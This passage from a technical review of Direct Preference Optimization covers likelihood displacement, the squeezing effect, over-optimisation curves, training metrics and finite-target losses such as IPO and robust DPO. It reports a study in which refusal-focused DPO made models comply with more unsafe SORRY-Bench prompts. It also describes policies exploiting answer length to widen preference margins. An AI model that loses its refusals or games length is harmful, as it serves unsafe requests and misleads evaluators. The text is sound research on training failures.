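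They tested this by training GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset the two answers were "Positive" and "Negative". In the others, both answers ended with the same words, either "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". The preferred answer's log-probability rose only in the single-word version, and it fell further with the long ending than with the short one. The gradients on "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those on the shared words were strongly aligned. The test is clean because the datasets differ in little besides the shared text, though few real pairs are this alike. DPO also lowered both answers' log-probabilities in Mistral 7B on real comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

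### Where the probability goes

Fisch and colleagues answer this question exactly for a bag-of-words policy, which is simple enough to follow through training. The policy ignores context and word order. Each token $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, which starts at zero, and every position in the answer draws its token independently with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. For two answers of equal length, let $\Delta$ list how many more times each token occurs in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. Each training step moves the scores in the direction of $\Delta$, so after any number of steps $\theta = \tau\Delta$, where $\tau$ grows as training continues.

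For example, suppose the vocabulary has five words, the preferred answer is "the film was great" and the rejected one is "the film was awful". The score of "great" is $\tau$, the score of "awful" is $-\tau$, and the scores of the shared words stay at zero. The margin is $2\tau$.

| Margin $h$ | Probability of "the film was great" | Probability of "great great great great" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
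| 1.3 | 0.0022 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.92 |

Fisch and colleagues prove this behaviour in general. In Proposition 3, they compare the preferred answer with a string that repeats only the token that most distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. The preferred answer's log-probability falls behind that string's in proportion to $\tau$, unless every token in the preferred answer already distinguishes it equally well. In Proposition 2, they prove only that an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability never rises from one step to the next, so the probability itself can rise at first, as it does in the table.

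Overlap between the two answers causes the preferred answer's probability to fall. If the vocabulary had eight words, and the preferred answer used four of them once each and the rejected answer used the other four, all four preferred words would gain equally. The preferred answer's probability would rise from 0.0002 towards 0.004. Fisch and colleagues point out that the effect of overlap makes early stopping awkward, because the policy degenerates on similar pairs while it still underfits more distinct ones.

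A real language model takes account of the preceding words, so it is less likely to write "great" four times. But its updates also amplify the difference between two answers, and that difference can point in a direction quite unlike the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues show how this happens even when each answer is a single token. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each candidate token by the inner product of that embedding with the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer one token over another pushes the hidden embedding along the difference between the two tokens' vectors.

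Suppose the vectors represented only agreement, with "Yes" at $+1$, "No" at $-1$ and "Never" at $-2$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then $+1$, so a model that learns to prefer "No" over "Never" moves towards agreement. If it starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", then at $h = 2$ the DPO loss has fallen, but the probabilities are 0.13, 0.86 and 0.001, making "Yes" the most likely answer.

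Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten such runs.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
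|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

The last row shows the largest fall in probability, but the fall is harmless because the responses that gained probability were variants such as "yes" in lower case. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO, and with models that had not gone through SFT. Earlier explanations attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or the initial SFT. These runs show that displacement can occur without any of these factors.

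These results also seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who find that preferred answers don't become less likely when each answer is a single token. The results differ mostly because the two analyses train different parameters. Yuan and colleagues prove their result for a model with a fixed hidden embedding and trainable token vectors, so changing one token's score has no effect on another's. Razin and colleagues let the hidden embedding change, which affects every token's score. Training a full network changes both the embedding and the token vectors, so the outcome depends on the model and on the tokens. "Positive" and "Negative", for example, are far apart in meaning, while "No" and "Never" differ mainly in strength.

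### Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely

The preferred answer can also lose probability when the two answers have little in common. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace this to the softmax, the function that turns a model's token scores into probabilities. When a gradient step of size $s$ pushes down one token, that token's score drops by $s$ times one minus its probability. Every other token's score rises by $s$ times its own probability, so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase.

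Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last is rejected. A gradient step of size 1 against it changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The top token gains 0.10, but only 0.008 of that comes from the rejected token. The rest comes from the two middle tokens, so a preferred token would lose probability if it were one of them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They show that, for a single prediction, the rejected token always falls and the most likely of the other tokens always rises. The remaining tokens only tend to fall, and the tendency is stronger when the distribution is peaked and when the rejected token was already unlikely.

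DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, and this can cancel the squeeze. If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, and the scores can move independently, the two pushes have equal and opposite effects on every other token. Longer answers have different contexts after the first token where they differ, so the effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that their one-token analysis simplifies what happens, but it fits an odd result in their training runs. They tracked many answers similar to the preferred or rejected ones, and none gained probability during DPO. They suggest that the missing probability went to whatever output was already most likely, and that this may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

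On this account, squeezing is worst when both answers are unlikely under the policy, as they probably are if they were written by people or another model. Answers that the policy itself generated are usually more likely, and Ren and Sutherland offer this as a reason why DPO tends to work better on them.

In DPO, the factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ weakens the push on pairs that the policy already separates well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that take images as well as text, argues that this is often not enough for "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives a low probability. One reason is that the margin $h$ measures change since the reference model, so every pair starts at $h = 0$, where the factor is 0.5, even if the reference model gave the rejected answer a tiny probability. At $h = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor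 is still 0.27. A considerable part of DPO's training therefore goes into suppressing answers that the model would never have given.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a geometric account of the same effect, in which training against rejected answers makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The paper treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms, but it is more useful to distinguish them, because displacement is an outcome and squeezing is one way it can happen. The concern also extends beyond fixed datasets. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same framework to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that generates new answers at every iteration, and defines a score meant to identify harmful tokens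 before each update.

### Similar pairs and lost refusals

If similarity causes displacement, a developer should be able to find the dangerous pairs before training. Razin and colleagues derive a score for this, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Add up the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred answer to get a vector $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_l$. Then

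$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, under which the preferred answer becomes less likely if $g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_w\|^2$ is positive. CHES is easier to compute because it needs only one pass of the model over the dataset before training, with no gradients. However, it is an approximation. The exact expression weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2, and Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one after finding that most are positive in practice.

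To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and took five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They then ran DPO on each subset. The preferred answers' log-probabilities fell more on subsets with higher scores, and rose on the lowest-scoring ones. Neither the number of edits separating the two answers nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the falls.

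Some of the score's success may come from answer length rather than similarity of content. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have a positive inner product (over 99% of the time for Llama 3 8B on this dataset), so a long rejected answer raises the score by adding more terms. High-scoring pairs often had rejected answers longer than the preferred ones. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version of the score when they filter data.

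Their most worrying experiment concerns safety training. They had instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each generate two answers to unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. They then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs, solely to make it refuse. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

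For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one, much as it had with "Never" and "No", and probability shifted to compliant answers. Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. The models had generated these answers themselves, so the experiment also makes Ren and Sutherland's account less reassuring. Sampling from the policy avoids rejected answers to which the policy assigns low probability, but it does not make the two answers in a pair different from each other.

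When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. It raised them more than adding a supervised term on the preferred answers did, a remedy discussed in a later section. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The filter therefore has to discard about 85% of the pairs or more, which is a drawback when preference data are scarce. The removed pairs were mostly two refusals or two non-refusals, so a developer who already has refusal labels might get much of the benefit by dropping those pairs directly, although the study did not test this. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from varied models caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals.

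Razin and Yuan and their colleagues experimented on language models that date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 8 billion parameters. The mechanisms do not obviously depend on model size, but their numerical results may not hold for current models.

### When is a decline harmless?

Some decline should be expected whenever training changes the policy. By the approximation from Rafailov and colleagues described earlier, after SFT on the preferred answers, their average log-ratio is close to minus the forward KL. The forward KL starts at zero and can never be negative, so any change in the policy's answers, good or bad, must lower the average log-ratio.

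The argument is sound but sometimes overstated. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a version in which DPO "inevitably" lowers the likelihood of the preferred answers. That is true only as far as the approximation holds. In some of the runs by Yuan and colleagues on Reddit summaries, both answers became more likely on evaluation data. Apart from sampling error, this could not happen if the preferred answers were a fair sample of the reference model's own writing. Preferred answers also became more likely in the low-scoring subsets of Razin and colleagues, but that rise was on the training pairs, which a policy can memorise.

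A large fall in an answer's log-probability can result from either a trivial or a serious change in the policy's behaviour. A fall of 10 over an answer of 40 tokens makes each token on average 0.78 times as likely as before. If a policy learned to begin all but one in 22,000 answers with the same polite phrase, and otherwise wrote as before, every preferred answer without the phrase would lose about 10 in log-probability, but readers would hardly care. The log-probability of a refusal could fall by the same amount if the policy learned to comply with unsafe prompts in all but one of 22,000 answers.

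Rafailov and colleagues checked how the decline in preferred answers' likelihood relates to quality. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC. They used the average fall in the preferred answers' log-probability on held-out data as a proxy for the forward KL, and plotted the win rate against the square root of that fall. As the fall grew, the win rate first rose, then dropped after a certain point. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are "even necessary for improvement".

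The rising part of the curve shows that a decline isn't always harmful. It is harder to justify calling the decline necessary. If the approximation holds, every policy that differs from the reference shows a decline, so the decline would accompany improvement without having to cause it. The falling part may show only that the policy had moved too far in general, because the plot closely resembles the one with ordinary KL on the horizontal axis. The plot also doesn't show which answers gained probability.

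Whether the decline is harmful depends on which answers gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where a prompt has many acceptable answers and the lost probability can easily go to another good one. Yuan and colleagues point to tasks where this is less likely, such as mathematics and programming with human-written solutions, or training a small model on a stronger one's answers. In these tasks the preferred answer may be about the best available, so moving away from it would do little to improve the policy. There are even fewer alternatives when the preferred answer is a refusal. The probability it loses must go either to another refusal or to an answer that isn't one, and counting refusals in newly generated answers shows which has happened.

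## How much do trained models degrade, and which measurements show it?

Refusals are easy to count, but most answers differ in quality by degree, so researchers measure degradation by tracking a model's win rate during training. Rafailov and colleagues did this for three direct alignment methods, three model sizes and seven values of $\beta$, or 63 combinations.

### Reddit summaries and the hump-shaped curve

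They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with SFT on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained each model on 92,000 comparisons between summaries for one epoch (one pass through the data), using DPO, IPO or SLiC. At four points during each run and at its end, they sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. They randomised the order of each pair because such judges tend to favour one position.

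For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL from the reference model up to a point and then fell. Under loose constraints, most of the 6.9B runs did best after 25% of the epoch, and their win rates then declined while KL kept rising. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. The decline therefore began soon after warmup ended, although with so few checkpoints the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

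With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip in one run could be noise. The result is convincing because the same hump appeared across methods and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues also found it for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

The smallest model, Pythia 1B, degraded most. At the same $\beta$, it reached much higher KLs than the larger models, had lower win rates and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. Still larger models may over-optimise less, but three sizes from one model family are a weak basis for extrapolation.

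Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the curve from Gao and colleagues' RLHF study, $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL, using the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. It peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where its height is $b\,d^*$. If $R$ stands for the gain over the starting model, a policy at a quarter of the best KL has 85% of the maximum gain and one at four times the best KL has 61%, so stopping early loses less of the gain than overshooting by the same factor.

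The 61% figure is unreliable, however, because a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula. A quadratic that starts at zero and has the same peak gives 75% of the gain at a quarter of the best KL and none at four times the best KL. The data therefore support a rise in quality followed by a fall, but they don't establish how steep the fall is beyond the range of the experiments.

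### Longer answers

Length is one of the simplest features a policy can exploit. If annotators chose the longer answer more often, the policy can widen many margins at once by favouring length. Rafailov and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who found that DPO models wrote longer and longer answers during training, while their win rate eventually stopped improving.

One remedy is to penalise length in the original objective. If each token costs $\alpha$ and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, the steps that led to the DPO loss now lead to

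$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

If $\alpha = 0.02$ and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the added term is 1. At the start of training, the loss gradient with respect to the margin is then about half as large for this pair as it would be under ordinary DPO. If the rejected answer were 50 tokens longer instead, the gradient would be about one and a half times as large. The policy therefore learns less from preferences that length could explain.

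When Rafailov and colleagues tried length regularisation on the 2.8B model, the win rate still rose and then fell. The regularised model did better once they corrected the win rates for length, but it did worse than the ordinary model under weak KL constraints. They suggest that the regularisation might even aggravate over-optimisation. The formula helps explain why the decline persisted. The length term shifts each pair's starting point, but the loss still keeps falling as $h$ grows and still has no term for answers outside the dataset.

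They also measured how well an answer's length alone predicts its log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, using answers sampled from each trained model. Length explained more of the variation in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features first. That is plausible, but part of the correlation comes from how the log-ratio is calculated. It is a sum over tokens, and the terms are positive on average for a policy's own samples, so longer answers would tend to have larger log-ratios even if training had taught the policy nothing about length.

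### Worse than before training?

A policy past its peak may still be better than the model it started from. The Pythia experiments compared each policy's summaries with summaries from the dataset, so a falling win rate there shows only that the policy has become worse than its best checkpoint. Comparing the policy directly with its starting model is more informative, because a win rate below 50% then means that preference training made the model worse overall.

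Models can degrade quickly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained with DPO on the TL;DR comparisons, its win rate against the original model was already well below 50% in the second epoch. Some of the harm may come from the data. The model may already write better summaries than many in this older dataset, so learning to prefer one of those over another might not help it much.

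Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found a slower decline. They trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions with a model as judge. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly in every base model they tested in this experiment. The study included three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B, but the settings they discuss for these win-rate curves cover only the three smaller models.

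The peak came within a quarter of an epoch in many of the Pythia runs, but after several epochs in the runs by Barla and colleagues. The difference is unsurprising, since Barla and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters (small added matrices, roughly 1% of the parameters) and left the rest of each model frozen. A safe number of epochs in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to another. Both 2026 papers also propose replacements for DPO, so their authors had less reason to tune DPO carefully.

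### Why loss and accuracy mislead

Developers can track the loss and the implicit reward accuracy (the share of preference pairs with a positive margin) during training without extra evaluation, but neither predicted win rate well in the Pythia experiments. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relation to win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates, and it disappeared within each model size. Loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did, whereas in pretraining and SFT a lower loss usually goes with better performance.

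The loss on held-out pairs doesn't reliably show whether a model's answers have degraded. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate, and that better win rates went with higher losses. One reason may be that the held-out loss depends heavily on the policy's confidence. Suppose a policy ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly. If $\beta h$ is 1 on those pairs and −1 on the rest, the average loss is 0.61. If training scales these values up to 4 and −4, the policy still ranks the same pairs correctly, but the loss doubles to 1.22. This increase could occur whether the policy's answers have become better or worse.

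The loss also doesn't show how far the policy has moved, because the margin that produces a given loss depends on $\beta$. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, reports runs whose training or validation loss curves were nearly the same while their KL divergence from the reference differed several-fold.

Even $\beta$ does not reliably predict KL. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 using plain gradient descent on small batches, keeping the learning rate fixed and averaging over five seeds. Loosening the constraint from $\beta = 0.01$ to $\beta = 0.002$ raised the KL from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, as expected. At 0.83, a token that the policy samples is typically 2.3 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. But when $\beta$ was much smaller, the policy hardly moved.

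The reason is the slope of the loss, given earlier as $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ in size: a tiny $\beta$ makes for tiny updates. Suppose training effectively stalls on a pair once the slope drops below some tolerance $\tau$. The margin then stops at

$$h_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big) \qquad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau$$

and below $\beta = 2\tau$ the policy never leaves the reference. The margin is largest near $\beta = 4.6\,\tau$, which was about 0.0028 in these runs. The formula puts the margin at $\beta = 0.01$ at 0.65 times the margin at $\beta = 0.002$, and the two measured KLs happen to have the same ratio. This is a description more than a test, because Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same runs. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, also partly hide the effect until $\beta$ is very small. A low KL at such a $\beta$ may mean only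 that the model has barely trained.

### Entropy, diversity and lost facts

Log-probabilities of the preferred answers are more informative than the loss, as long as one doesn't assume that higher is better. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tracked them in Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, at six settings each, on UltraFeedback and on a larger private dataset. They then used a separate reward model to score the answers to 433 prompts against those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and converted the difference in score into a win probability.

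Shi and colleagues got the best results when the preferred answers' log-probability was intermediate. Runs that kept preferred answers most likely did worse, as did runs with the widest gap between preferred and rejected answers. On UltraFeedback, with DPO and IPO, win probability fell after 1,000 steps, roughly the middle of the epoch, in the runs with the widest gaps. These results agree with those of Rafailov and colleagues, who found that win rate rose and then fell as preferred answers became less likely, and they extend the finding to a 35B model. Output length probably doesn't explain the pattern, because Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between it and the preferred answers' log-probability.

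They then looked for a signal that the fall has gone too far, and proposed the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. Entropy is high when these tokens are about equally likely and low when one of them dominates. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only three candidates, of which the first is the one in the preferred answer:

| Stage of training | Preferred token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
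|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The preferred token loses probability throughout. At first this makes the output more varied, which Shi and colleagues associate with better answers to unfamiliar prompts. Later the probability concentrates on another token, and entropy falls. In their DPO and IPO runs, entropy often changed direction at about the same time as the win probability. Entropy alone is ambiguous because it would also fall if the policy became more confident in a good answer, so one has to read it together with the log-probability of the preferred answers.

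In the hinge-loss runs, by contrast, entropy kept rising while the total probability of the top ten tokens shrank, so the models increasingly sampled from the long tail of unlikely tokens. Shi and colleagues warn that this makes outputs more random and can lead a model to switch languages mid-answer. A developer who checked only for falling entropy would have missed this problem.

Preference training can also reduce a model's factual knowledge, or at least its ability to produce it. On the trivia question sets Natural Questions and TriviaQA, checkpoints that gave preferred answers lower log-probabilities also scored lower. The usual score counts matching words, so a correct answer in a new style could score poorly. Shi and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o grade the answers. The grades were higher, but the trend was similar. This is only a correlation, and a policy that moves far from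 its starting point may lose both factual accuracy and likelihood without one causing the other. The best checkpoint for open-ended prompts may not be the best for facts, so a single win rate can hide the trade-off.

### A lost skill or one never learned?

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, September 2026) shows how hard it can be to identify a lost skill. The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models to adjust a loudspeaker's equaliser in response to requests such as "make it warmer". The model must reply with two numbers in square brackets, which set the equaliser. They compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples new answers during training and here gave a reward of −1 to any answer in the wrong format. The test requests all concerned vocal clarity, which was absent from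 training. The table gives the share of answers in the correct format.

| $\beta$ | GRPO, 0.5B model | GRPO, 1.5B model | DPO, 0.5B model | DPO, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

Stylianou and colleagues interpret the DPO results as "format collapse". On their account, a low $\beta$ lets the policy drift towards malformed answers that no pair in the fixed dataset covers, whereas GRPO penalises such answers as soon as they appear. This fits the theory well, but the first row, where $\beta = 0$, can't support it. At that value the DPO loss is $\log 2$ for every policy and its gradient is zero, so the models would not have trained with the standard loss. The two zeros in that row therefore probably describe the untrained models. GRPO at $\beta = 0$ loses only its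 KL penalty and can still learn from its reward.

If so, the untrained models couldn't produce the format from the short prompt used here, and the other DPO results may show a skill only partly learned. The study reports the untrained models only with a long, expert-written prompt. With that prompt, the smaller model got the format right 54% of the time and the larger model 100%. Testing them with the short prompt would have shown whether DPO had destroyed a skill. The larger model's drop from 69% to 10% at the highest $\beta$ is hard to explain either way, and the study gives repeated runs only for a method that combines GRPO and DPO. Still, the results show that DPO was much less dependable than GRPO on this task.

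### What to log during training

No single measurement detects all of these failures, but the following set would detect most of them. Each measurement should be taken first on the starting model, using the same prompts and sampling settings throughout.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Failure it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled KL | Average $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy generates for held-out prompts | Drift towards text that the reference rarely produces | Whether the new text is worse |
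| Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, logged separately | Run both models on held-out pairs | Likelihood displacement, which the margin hides | Which answers gained the probability |
| Entropy and total probability of the top ten tokens | Record them while the policy generates answers | Fixation on a few poor tokens, or increasingly random text | Whether a fall in entropy is healthy confidence |
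| Length | Count tokens in generated answers | Exploitation of length | Whether the extra text is useful |
| Judged quality | Compare generated answers with the starting model's, with and without a correction for length | Over-optimisation itself | Errors and biases that the judge shares with the training labels |
| Skill tests | Score factual questions, refusals and required formats | Lost skills that an average win rate conceals | Skills that nobody thought to test |

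Sampled KL and judged quality are most useful together. If quality falls while KL stays low, over-optimisation is a less likely cause than a problem with the judge or a small but harmful change in behaviour, such as the model complying with a few requests it used to refuse.

Judging is the most expensive of these measurements and among the noisiest. A developer needs about 770 prompts, three times as many as in the Pythia experiments, to distinguish a 5-point fall between two checkpoints from chance at the usual 95% level, unless using the same prompts for both checkpoints reduces the noise. The token-level measurements need no judge, so a developer can take them far more often. Shi and colleagues monitored training every 50 steps. A change in the direction of entropy or a sudden rise in sampled KL can indicate which checkpoints are worth judging.

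## Does giving the margin a finite target help?

When a preference pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Three methods give the margin a finite target. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets the same target for every pair, label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain, and reward distillation takes the target from a separate reward model's scores. With all three, widening the margin past its target no longer lowers the loss. Experiments so far suggest that a finite target does little good by itself and helps mostly when it reflects how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

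### A constant target: IPO and the hinge loss

Azar and colleagues derive IPO by changing what the policy maximises. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the dataset's answers come from. Their general objective, for a single prompt, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty as $\beta$ does in RLHF. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as in RLHF. IPO replaces the log-odds, which have no upper limit, with $\Psi(q) = q$. The policy then maximises its chance of beating an answer from $\mu$, which can't exceed 1.

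Write $w(y)$ for the average probability that $y$ beats an answer from $\mu$. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{w(y)/\tau}$ and rescales, so the margin between two answers is

$$h^* = \frac{w(y) - w(y')}{\tau}$$

Since $w$ lies between 0 and 1, this margin is never more than $1/\tau$, even if annotators are unanimous.

A dataset contains individual choices and not the values of $w$. Azar and colleagues prove that a squared loss on the choices has the same minimum, provided that both answers in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$. Each pair enters the loss twice. With the preferred answer first, the target for $h$ is $1/\tau$, and with the rejected answer first, it is 0. Averaging the two gives

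$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term is constant, so the loss is lowest at $h = 1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 for $\tau = 0.1$.

Other papers use different notation for the same method. Rafailov and colleagues write the target as $1/\beta$, so their $\beta$ equals $2\tau$, and setting $\beta$ to 0.1 gives a target of 10, whereas setting $\tau$ to 0.1 gives 5. The scale of the loss also varies. The 2023 preprint by Azar and colleagues uses $(h - 1/(2\tau))^2$, the published version multiplies this by $\tau$, and the form given earlier in terms of $\beta$ is $(\beta h - 1)^2$. With the target at 5, the slopes of these losses at the start of training are 10, 1 and 0.4. Adam rescales gradients, which largely removes the effect of these differences, but under plain gradient descent they act like very different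 learning rates.

When a pair has several labels and a share $q$ of them favours answer A, IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of $h = (2q-1)/(2\tau)$. Suppose the true preference for A is 0.8 and $\tau = 0.1$. IPO's target margin is then 3, and a unanimous sample raises it only to 5, whereas DPO's target at $\beta = 0.1$ would rise from 13.9 to infinity. But every pair with a single label has the same IPO target, whether 55% or 99% of annotators would have made that choice. The squared loss also reduces any margin above the target, even if the policy has correctly learned that one answer is far better.

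The hinge loss in SLiC also stops widening a margin at $h = 1/\beta$. The loss is flat beyond that point, so it does not reduce the margin if updates on other pairs widen it further through shared parameters.

### Softened labels and corrected labels

Label smoothing keeps DPO's logistic loss but assigns a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the possibility that the label is wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad \text{lowest at} \qquad \beta h = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

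Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023, which gives the margin $h$ a finite target. With label smoothing of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target is $\beta h = 2.2$, as if nine out of ten annotators had preferred the chosen response.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing gives the wrong answer when some labels really are flipped. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and annotation errors flip 10% of the labels. Then 74% of the recorded labels favour A. With plenty of labels, DPO would settle at $\beta h = 1.05$ instead of the correct 1.39, and smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would lower this further, to 0.81. Their noise-corrected loss, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

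$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(h) - \varepsilon\, L(-h)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}, \qquad L(h) = -\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so with enough data the policy settles at 1.39.

It does not give a single label a finite target, however. Because $L(-h) = L(h) + \beta h$, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = L(h) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta h$$

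Both terms fall as $h$ grows, and the second falls without limit. The DPO loss flattens out, but the slope of the corrected loss never drops below $\varepsilon\beta/(1-2\varepsilon)$ in size. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is a quarter of DPO's initial slope, so the corrected loss keeps widening the margin long after DPO would have almost stopped. If a share $q$ of a pair's labels favours A, the target for $h$ satisfies $\sigma(\beta h) = (q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and is finite only when $q$ lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. The table gives the target for $\beta h$ under each loss, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

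| Labels favouring A | DPO | Label smoothing | Noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.52 | Infinite |
| 10 of 10, or 1 of 1 | Infinite | 2.20 | Infinite |

Noise correction therefore removes a bias that matters when labels are plentiful, but it makes unbounded margins more likely when labels are scarce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents it as a remedy for overfitting to noise and suggests values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2. That advice is reasonable for a large dataset in which similar prompts share information, but it doesn't give the margin a finite target.

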